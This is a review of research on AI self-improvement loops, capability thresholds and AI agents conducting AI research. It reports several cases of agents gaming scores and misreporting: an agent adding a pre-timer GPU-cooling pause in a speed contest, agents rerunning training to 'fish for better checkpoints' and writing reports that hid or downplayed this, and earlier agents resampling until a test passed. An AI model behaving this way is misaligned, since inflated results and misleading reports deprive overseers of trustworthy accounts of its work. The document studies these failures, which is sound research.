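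Sol's final harness raised its average score on five benchmarks that it had never encountered from 58.5% to 70.9%, mostly because of one repair. Almost all of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions to be answered from a large collection of web pages, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The original harness had crashed on 65 of the 100 questions because searches returned too much text. Once the harness truncated long output, Sol answered 57 of those 65 correctly. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

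The edits therefore did no visible harm on new kinds of task, but they helped mainly where the original harness had the same defect. For Sol, nearly all the improvement came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. GLM-5.3 is a partial exception, since more than half of its gain came from tasks it had previously completed with a wrong answer.

Later rounds can also undo earlier gains. Xu gave Sol two more rounds on a new benchmark, which raised its score on tasks with images by 10 points, but its average on the original five benchmarks fell by 2.7 points, largely because a new rule made one category of tasks impossible. The loop had included some old tasks to prevent this, but none from that category.

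Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried eight new harness versions either in two rounds of four or in four rounds of two. With five different solvers on three classification tasks, two rounds scored higher every time, by an average of 2.9 points. Trying more alternatives at once therefore helped more than building on earlier results, whereas four rounds should have done better if gains compounded. But the model writing the new versions kept the same harness throughout, so this experiment could not detect an improvement in the writer.

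The improvements in STOP and Xu's loop could in principle compound, because both use the improved harness to make the next edit. Shah and Kathrotia point to two more such systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine, which rewrote their own tools for editing files. A better editing tool helps with every later edit, so this is recursive improvement in Yampolskiy's sense.

The experiments were not set up to measure whether each gain exceeds the last. STOP scored improvers on the sample task, and Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver can be better at the task without being better at improving itself. Xu tested the original harness and the versions after rounds five and seven, but none in between. The limit on new code also shrank from 500 lines in the first round to 100 in the fifth, which would have made acceleration hard to see.

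A direct test would give one model the same harness to edit and the same records in two runs, one on its original harness and one on its improved harness. If the improved harness led to better edits, the loop would have improved its ability to improve. Even then, *r* might be well below 1, because the model's weights stay fixed and limit what any harness can help it do.

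## Testing whether the evidence shows a threshold

In several of the experiments so far, a loop helped the larger models and failed with the smaller ones, which suggests that a loop needs some minimum capability. Some minimum must exist, since a model that produces random text cannot correct itself. But the failure of a few small models does not establish either of the stronger claims that people often mean by a threshold: that the change from failure to success is sudden, or that a single number such as base accuracy determines which models succeed.

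### A crossing point without a jump

Seven hypothetical models of increasing capability each revise their answers to questions they get right half the time. From each model to the next, the fix rate rises by 3 percentage points and the break rate falls by 2.

| Model | Fix rate | Break rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | −7.5 points |
| 2 | 8% | 18% | −5.0 |
| 3 | 11% | 16% | −2.5 |
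| 4 | 14% | 14% | 0 |
| 5 | 17% | 12% | +2.5 |
| 6 | 20% | 10% | +5.0 |
| 7 | 23% | 8% | +7.5 |

The loop has a real capability threshold at model 4, even though the result improves by the same 2.5 points at every step. A researcher who tested only models 1 and 7 would see a clear loss and a clear gain, and might assume there was a jump between them.

If the line is straight, results from the first three models are enough to predict that the fourth will break even, but if the change is sudden, failures below the threshold can't be used to predict success above it.

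Noise also makes the crossing point hard to locate. With 400 questions per model, the margin of error would be 3 to 4 points, too wide to tell whether model 3 loses accuracy or model 5 gains it.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Researchers have had a similar argument about emergent abilities, which are abilities that seem to be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the apparent jumps come from the scoring. If each token of an answer is right with probability *q*, and errors are independent, then an answer of *L* tokens is entirely right with probability

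accuracy = *q*^*L*

The table applies this to answers of ten tokens.

| Each token right | Average wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of right answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the jump, because on 100 questions the models in the first two rows would probably score zero and appear to have no ability.

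Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring method could explain why GPT-3 models had seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance when only fully correct answers counted. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers also deliberately created a jump in networks that reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly with network size, but the number of images reconstructed to within a chosen error limit rose abruptly.

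All-or-nothing scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct, can create a false threshold for a self-improvement loop. Suppose a loop raises every model's per-token accuracy by 5 percentage points. On ten-token answers, a model that starts at 50% per-token accuracy goes from 0.1% of answers correct to 0.3%, while one that starts at 90% goes from 35% to 60%, so the loop appears to work only for the stronger model.

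Pass-or-fail scoring can make a gain look sudden or hide a small gain in a weak model, but it cannot turn an improvement on a question into a loss. If revision makes every token more reliable, it also makes the whole answer more likely to be right. Scoring therefore does not explain why code edits damaged the harnesses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna while stronger models improved theirs.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities of language models were illusions, not that the models have none. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises one of the statistics they used, which divides the total rise in score by the size of a typical step between successive models. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, which is too low to count as a jump even though the last step is 70 percentage points.

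Other evidence suggests that some thresholds remain when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They compared performance with pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. On eight sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which covered exams and school maths, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the flat stretch remained when they measured the probability the model gave to the right option. Below a loss of 2.2, performance improved gradually rather than jumping.

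Other experiments have found more abrupt changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models were trained to add numbers, starting from different random initializations. Their scores on longer numbers fell into separate clusters, even when the scoring was continuous. A researcher who trains only one model of each size could therefore mistake luck for a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. Neither experiment involved a self-improvement loop, but they make it unsafe to assume that every loop's gain rises smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent jump remains under a different metric, prompt or subset of questions, and whether a mechanism explains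 it.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Most comparisons include too few models to locate a threshold. For example, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* proposes a 30% minimum, but that figure depends on a wide gap between two Gemma models. Even if size had no effect, the gains of three models would increase with model size one time in six.

Size is also an unreliable measure of skill. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, models of different sizes performed about equally well when they had the same pre-training loss. Song and colleagues found that two Qwen models, each with half a billion weights, differed in how well they judged their own answers. Researchers can vary skill while holding size constant by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

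A successful loop can raise a strong model's score only slightly if the score is already near the maximum. In tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gained just 3 points on the logic problems, but this eliminated all of its errors. On average, the five models eliminated about 66% of theirs.

When there is more room for improvement, a stronger model may gain as much as a weaker one. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B learned from its own failures and raised its score on GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI assistants, by 16.4 points, from 59.4% to 75.8%. That is equivalent to solving about 40% of the tasks it had failed. The weaker Qwen3.6-27B gained between 15.5 and 18.0 points on the study's three benchmarks. These results show no threshold between the two models, though both may be well above a threshold.

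A prompt may suit one model better than another. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, describes tests in which models had to continue from faulty reasoning. Adding "Wait," improved accuracy, and adding "Wait, I made a mistake" improved it more. Accuracy with the shorter cue was close to a weighted average of accuracy with no cue and accuracy with the longer cue, where the longer cue's weight was the share of cases in which the model responded to "Wait," by openly looking for an error. This share rose with training, so less trained models did worse with the shorter cue partly because they looked for errors less often. The longer cue also reveals that the reasoning is wrong, information a model would not normally have.

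A fairer comparison would try the same number of prompts on every model, then use a separate set of questions to choose the best prompt for each. Stav and colleagues suggest treating an unusually high revision rate as a sign that a prompt needs adjustment.

Researchers should also compare each loop with a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation. Huang and colleagues did this for debate by matching the number of responses, but matching the number of tokens is more accurate if the responses differ in length.

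This comparison is especially important because voting has its own threshold. If a model's attempts at two-answer questions are independent and it is right 60% of the time on every question, voting raises its accuracy to 64.8% with three votes and 73.3% with nine. If it is right 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 35.2% and 26.7%. Voting involves no self-checking, so a loop that merely gives a model several tries could produce the same pattern. Researchers should therefore plot the loop's accuracy minus the vote's accuracy against base capability. For a loop that trains the model, a suitable control uses the same number of generated answers and training steps but rewards only the answers' format.

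The same self-improvement loop can seem useless for a weak model because the test is too hard and for a strong one because the test is too easy. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning helped most when a model had partly learned the necessary skills. If the model had limited earlier exposure to hard problems, reinforcement learning raised the share of even harder problems it solved within 128 attempts by more than 22 percentage points, but it added little if that exposure had been thorough.

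One remedy is to give each model questions it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Researchers should choose the questions using one set of attempts and measure starting accuracy with another. Otherwise some of the apparent gain will come from questions on which the model was unlucky the first time.

### Habits of checking and backtracking

Two models of similar size and starting score can respond very differently to the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 3B with Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of reinforcement learning with rewards for correct solutions, Qwen reached about 60%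 and Llama about 30%.

The researchers traced the difference to four habits: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed these habits before training, especially checking and backtracking, while Llama rarely did. Llama 3.1 70B showed more of them than the small Llama but seldom backtracked.

They then taught Llama the missing habits with examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong solutions worked as well as examples with right ones, provided they demonstrated the habits. Two controls, one with empty reasoning and one with filler text of the same length as the real examples, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not produce the gain.

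Llama could also learn the habits from sources other than the game. In another experiment, it trained on 8.3 million tokens of maths text selected for these habits and rewritten as questions with worked answers, and then improved about as much as Qwen. The same amount of maths text with few signs of the habits brought only limited improvement.

The likely explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that appears in successful attempts. The system sampled four attempts at each problem. If a model backtracks in 20% of its attempts, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the four will include backtracking. If it backtracks in 1%, the chance is 4%. The chance rises smoothly as backtracking becomes more frequent, but a model that rarely backtracks may appear stuck.

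These results are strong evidence that neither size nor starting accuracy alone predicts whether a loop will succeed, but weaker evidence that success requires a minimum level of the habits. Gandhi and colleagues call the habits necessary, but Llama improved somewhat without them, so on this task they were necessary only for the larger gain. The rewards depended on known correct solutions, so the experiment did not test whether a model could judge its own answers.

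### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues make a much broader claim by proposing a threshold for language models, analogous to von Neumann's. They identify it with introspection, meaning a system's ability to simulate its own workings.

Their argument starts from Kleene's second recursion theorem in the theory of computation, which implies that a program can obtain and use its own source code. They construct a program that reads its own code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified successor. They prove that a series of such edits can produce any program, and that a self-contained program that can make every such edit must include a description of itself and a way to read it.

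The theorems concern which edits are possible, and most possible edits are not improvements. One proof uses a program that accepts every change and works through the possibilities in order. This program has the required structure but needs no skill at any task, so the structure is not the same as a level of base capability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that having the structure does not guarantee better performance.

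A system can also make useful changes even if it can't make every possible one. GPT-5.6 Sol improved its harness with no access to its own weights, and people have improved computers for decades without a complete description of their own brains. These examples make it doubtful that a loop involving outside tests, tools and people needs complete introspection. They don't refute the conjecture, which concerns sustained improvement by a self-contained system.

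Zhang and colleagues base their claim that current models are below the threshold on a review of other studies. Early in the paper, they write that current architectures "remain bounded below a fundamental capability threshold", citing studies from 2023 to 2025. Later, they conclude only that the evidence does not establish complete introspection in current models, and they leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual. Without a scale for introspection, researchers cannot test whether systems closer to the threshold improve for longer.

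*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves another formal limit. If proposed changes can adapt to the procedure that judges them, no procedure that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject every other change. This result no longer holds when time is limited, the number of candidates is finite, and "improvement" means a higher score within those limits. Because the theorem applies equally to weak and strong systems, it cannot explain why a loop fails with a small model and works with a large one.

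### A decisive experiment

Two existing studies have parts of the right design. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to intermediate checkpoints. At the checkpoint after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school maths from about 2% to 18%. But at checkpoints up to 10 billion tokens, runs with some random seeds failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude those runs.

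A model with 4 billion weights started with higher accuracy on competition maths than a smaller model trained on the same text, but did not gain more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in maths and reasoning to the smaller model's training substantially increased its gain. Training data therefore mattered more than size. But Bansal and colleagues based the rewards on true answers, so their results cannot show where a threshold for self-judgement lies.

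*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* covers 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. As training compute increased, the models gradually got better at recovering from errors inserted into reasoning they were given. They recovered from their own errors less often, and this ability was less closely related to compute. The test of recovery from their own errors used only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly, so it does not measure how often models change correct answers to wrong ones (the break rate). The researchers hypothesise a critical threshold of self-reflection but do not demonstrate one.

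In a better experiment, researchers would train one model family from scratch at three sizes, using the same data, and save about 20 checkpoints at each size. They would run two separate loops from every checkpoint, one for revision and one for training on self-judged answers, because the thresholds may differ. They would use several random seeds and report every failed run. Training a second version of the family on text with more examples of checking and backtracking would help separate the effect of those habits from that of base accuracy.

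At each checkpoint, researchers testing for a threshold would separately measure how often the loop corrects wrong answers and how often it makes right answers wrong. They would use a graded score alongside the pass mark, and compare each loop with a majority vote or training control that used the same compute. In the example with seven models, about 14% of answers changed between right and wrong. At that rate, measuring the net change in accuracy to within one percentage point would take about 5,600 questions per checkpoint.

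The loops should run for at least ten rounds, since R-Zero improved for three before it declined. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) also supports a long run, because it found that models rewarded for their own certainty could still learn well from real tests if they switched to them early, but switching later left damage that training on the tests could not repair. Repeated rounds would also show *r*, the ratio of each gain to the previous one, which could stay below 1 even at checkpoints where the first round helps.

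Final scores should come from new kinds of task that were not used in the loop or to choose prompts. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that tests written by a system can favour a revised version of that system that does worse on a protected test.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The gain crosses zero at the same base accuracy for every size and training text | Base accuracy is a good guide to that loop's threshold |
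| The crossing point moves when the training text includes more checking | Habits matter as well as accuracy |
| The gain rises steadily through zero | The threshold is real but there is no jump |
| Runs from one checkpoint split into clear gains and clear losses | There may be a sudden change that an average would hide |
| The loop never does better than the equal-compute control | The benefit comes from extra attempts or training, not self-judgement |

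A threshold found this way would apply only to the model family and loops tested. Because Qwen and Llama responded so differently to the same training, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a second family before using the threshold to make predictions about other models.

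## AI agents doing AI research

An AI agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a command line. In a research loop, the agent proposes a change in how a model learns, runs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. Studies of this loop are less controlled than the checkpoint design just described. They compare finished models from different companies, and most cost too much to repeat many times.

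Agents tend to gain a lot from their own experiments when a program scores the results and known techniques are enough, but much less when a task calls for a new method. Claude Opus 4.8 did the engineering for two open-ended research questions but answered neither.

### Training contests

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 attempts by 18 models at the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed level of prediction error in as few training steps as possible. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed human record was 2,600. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access.

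A record counted only if the average error of eight training runs was below the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Agents in earlier experiments had exploited looser rules by drawing extra samples until one passed.

The table shows seven of the models. The gap is the 690 steps between the starting method and the human record.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Gap closed | Days of agent time | Steps saved on day 1 | Steps saved per day afterwards |
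|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 | 280 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 | 165 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 | 110 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 | 130 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,170 | 3,110 | 26.1% | 1.9 | 120 | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 | 56 | 0 |

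Progress slowed after the first day for every model in the table. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the rest of its run. The slowdown may be only because the easy improvements came first. Compounding was not possible, because the agents' weights stayed fixed and the small model they trained took no part in the research.

Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 at that point could be chance. Fable 5's final lead was larger partly because it ran three times as long. The gap between these two models and GPT-5.5 is much too large for chance or running time to explain.

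The models mostly had the same ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. They differed in how they handled evidence. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad training run, or mistook a bug in their own code for proof that the idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, retested old failures after the method had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together.

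Prime Intellect gave the agents a slightly exaggerated estimate of how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation for itself, and those runs cluster near the top of the results.

A model's rank also depends on the contest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports scores for a related version of the contest, which allows one GPU for less than a day. Terra, the middle-sized GPT-5.6 model, scored 14.5%, ahead of Sol at 9.7% and Luna at 1.7%. In Prime Intellect's runs, Terra closed 11.0% of the gap and came last of the three.

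In a similar contest, agents had to train a network to recognise small photographs with 94% accuracy as fast as possible on a single A100 GPU. The record was 1.98 seconds. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five runs of 100 million tokens. Fable 5's best run cut the time by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds. It trained the network on shrunken photographs first, because they are quicker to process, and then on full-size ones.

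Entrants in other image contests had long used this technique, but the public entries in this one had not. Four of Fable 5's five runs included some form of it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both considered it but never tried it, and in one run Opus 4.8 wrongly assumed that existing entries already used it. Neither model beat the record. Both started from an older, slower method and made most of their gains by shortening the training schedule.

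Fable 5's legitimate progress levelled off before its budget ran out. In its best run, it declared the work complete with about half its tokens left. When prompted to continue, it added a 60-second pause before timing began so that the GPU could cool. The contest's timer showed a total improvement of 22%, but only 7.6% was accepted after an audit.

### Fixing faults in small models

Agents have compared best with people on problems that allow many quick tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on an H200 GPU, and shared their results on a leaderboard. They tested roughly 150 methods per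 fault, or about 75 GPU-hours of training. Each method's score was the share of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance that it closed.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance and the human researchers 20%.

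The agents had a large advantage because they could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers could not refine the ideas they submitted. The agents' figure is also the highest of many noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chance does not explain the whole result, since the leading methods also helped on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

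The agents seem to have won by searching faster, and to have relied little on original ideas. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same approach from the literature. Runs that began with a researcher's idea did no better than runs where the agents chose their own direction.

Scores rose throughout the runs, while the variety of methods declined slightly. The gains may have weakened the model in other ways, because the best method for each fault lowered its score for following instructions. The check for lost capability could miss a fall of 11 points, so it mainly ruled out severe damage.

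Wen, Qiu and colleagues also report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Progress on that problem is also scored automatically.

### Choosing experiments

An agent can do badly in a training contest because it picks poor experiments or because it writes poor code. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) separates the two by having one fixed coding agent carry out whatever experiments the tested model designs. The benchmark has eight research tasks, and a run ends after 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time. A model's rating depends on how much compute it needs to match the best attempt by a human expert.

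Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would match an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

The final scores did not accelerate in this way, but doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models therefore reach a given result much sooner, but their final scores are not correspondingly higher. This pattern resembles the fast start and later slowdown in the training contests. TasteVal also supplies the research problem, so it does not test whether a model can find a problem worth solving.

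### Inventing a method

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether agents can improve on the best human methods in 12 areas of machine learning. In each of 140 tasks, the agent may change only one component, such as the training objective, and its method must work in at least three settings. The agent cannot raise its score by making the model larger. It sees the code for several strong human methods and can run three tests before submitting a result.

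On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human method for each task averages 42.6 rather than 50 because it does not always score highest on every measure.

| Model | First test | Final submission | Gain | Share of distance to human average closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 7.9 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | 8.4 | 52% |
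| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | 8.3 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 8.2 | 33% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | 6.7 | 26% |

All five models gained similar amounts from their own experiments, so these results don't suggest a capability threshold for learning from a few experiments. The stronger models look better in the last column only because they started closer to the human average. Part of each gain may come from submitting the best of three attempts, which would help even an agent that learned nothing between them.

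The weaker models scored higher when Lyu and colleagues asked them to optimise existing methods instead of inventing new ones, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same either way. Experts who read the submissions found that most of them recombined parts of the human methods the agents had seen. New components were rare, and the agents usually gave no reason why they should work.

Using more computing to sample many proposals or run more rounds of experiments often helped on simple tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, scores levelled off below that of the best human method. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies the best candidates, maintained or raised scores in the settings the agent could see but lowered them in a hidden one.

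Most agents did worse when they could plan their own experiments than when they had a fixed allowance. On five language-model tasks, they could divide the computing for two full training runs among smaller experiments of their choice. Only GPT-5.4 did better with this freedom, and it used little of its computing budget. Opus 4.6 used a lot of its budget and did worse.

These models date from early 2026 or before, but an October test used newer ones and a harder target. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method that matched a recent human one. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the method that trains a model on its own use of outside feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, almost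 twice what Fable 5 had for its best run in the language-model contest.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method, but Sol's method slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains made outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

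Both agents' reports overstated the results. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept those that happened to score best, and their working notes show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeats in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described ineffective mechanisms at length and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. People would therefore have to check every result, so such agents would save less time.

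Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised SDPO. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, but still did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when given the full text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble making a good idea work, as well as thinking of one.

InnovationEval so far covers only one invention, SDPO. This is a hard test, because SDPO is a successful published method and many human research projects produce nothing as good. A fairer comparison of agents with people would also require giving human researchers the same task and budget.

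### Open-ended research

Researchers often have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked authors from each paper to review the agent's work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data.

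The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and internet access. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU software, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no guidance on the research questions.

The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found a few minor results interesting, and the agents' early hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own. But the agents had abandoned promising hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. Kirgis and colleagues report that one agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

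Over 15 rounds of revision, an AI reviewer never recommended accepting the agents' work, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. In the earlier maths experiments, by contrast, models could fix many of their errors once they knew which answers were wrong. A badly designed study may need different data and a different idea, not just another calculation. Neither agent made a change of that size after the first ten hours.

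The AI reviewer listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones, so the agents gave all the problems similar weight. It is also unclear how well the reviewer judged papers, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. The choice of model or harness is therefore less likely to explain the failures, but two questions are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two of the paper's authors acknowledge in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that they are known for a particular position on self-improvement, which could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators with different views, and the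 group published the expert reviews.

A system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold in blind review. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review is also unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would fail a second review.

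In a further test in November, agents had 12 hours and access to H100 GPUs, and had to develop their own experiments and evaluation metrics. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models fell below the target on its 25 research challenges.

### One model training another

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, the smallest model in the same family. Post-training follows a model's initial training on text and teaches it particular skills and behaviour. An OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

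People had specified much of the job. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher told Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable GPUs, start the training script and check that everything was running correctly. OpenAI employee Jason Liu later said that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted it to a smaller model and ran the job. Liu estimated that without Sol, the work would have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

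That saves substantial labour, but it is evidence of engineering skill, not invention. OpenAI published no comparison between Sol's version of Luna and one that people had trained, so the effect on quality is unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. R&D World reports that METR concluded Sol does not enable fully automated AI research.

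The case also did not complete a self-improvement loop. For the loop to continue, the new model would have to be at least as good at research as the one that trained it. On OpenAI's own index of AI research tasks, Luna, the new model, scored 41.9%, while Sol, which trained it, scored 57.9%.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner came closer to a loop that could continue. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and raised the early Opus 4.8's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

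A model can therefore help train a stronger one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 could not change the training method. The goal was also to improve behaviour rather than research ability, so the result is weak evidence about whether a second round would gain more than the first.

### A possible series of thresholds

These results suggest that agents first learn to run experiments, then to tune known methods, then to invent new ones, and finally to judge which results matter. An earlier benchmark, *EXP-Bench*, provides a starting point for this sequence. It had agents carry out 461 tasks based on published AI papers. The agents scored between 20% and 35% on individual aspects such as design and implementation, but only 0.5% of complete experiments worked.

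| Ability | Earlier or weaker models | Newer or stronger models | Current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | 0.5% of complete experiments worked in *EXP-Bench* | Opus 4.8 did the engineering for two six-day projects | Reliable for many projects |
| Tuning known methods | GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap in the language-model contest | Fable 5 closed 82% | Strong and improving |
| Choosing experiments on a given problem | Slow improvement until December 2025 | Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' computing | At or above expert level |
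| Inventing methods | Opus 4.6 scored 36.0 against a human 42.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain | Weak in the few models tested |
| Judging which results matter | No comparable earlier test | Reviewers rejected both papers by Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways | No clear success yet |

The rise in the first row is probably less sudden than it looks. An experiment works only if all its parts do, and with all-or-nothing scores like this, steady improvement in the parts can look like a jump. The contest scores also range fairly continuously from 7% of the gap to 82%, with no break between models that can tune and models that cannot.

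The abilities also do not come in a strict order. In the tuning contest, strong agents were already better than weak ones at judging whether a small difference in error was real. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 knew about SDPO but could not get its full benefit, so agents can still fail at execution after the inventive step is done.

The type of feedback explains part of the pattern. Opus 4.8 made steady progress on the ten alignment faults, where each test took about half an hour and returned a score. The same model, with the same weights, produced two rejected papers where no such score existed. The capability an agent needs therefore depends on how quickly and reliably it can find out whether an idea works, as in the simpler loops.

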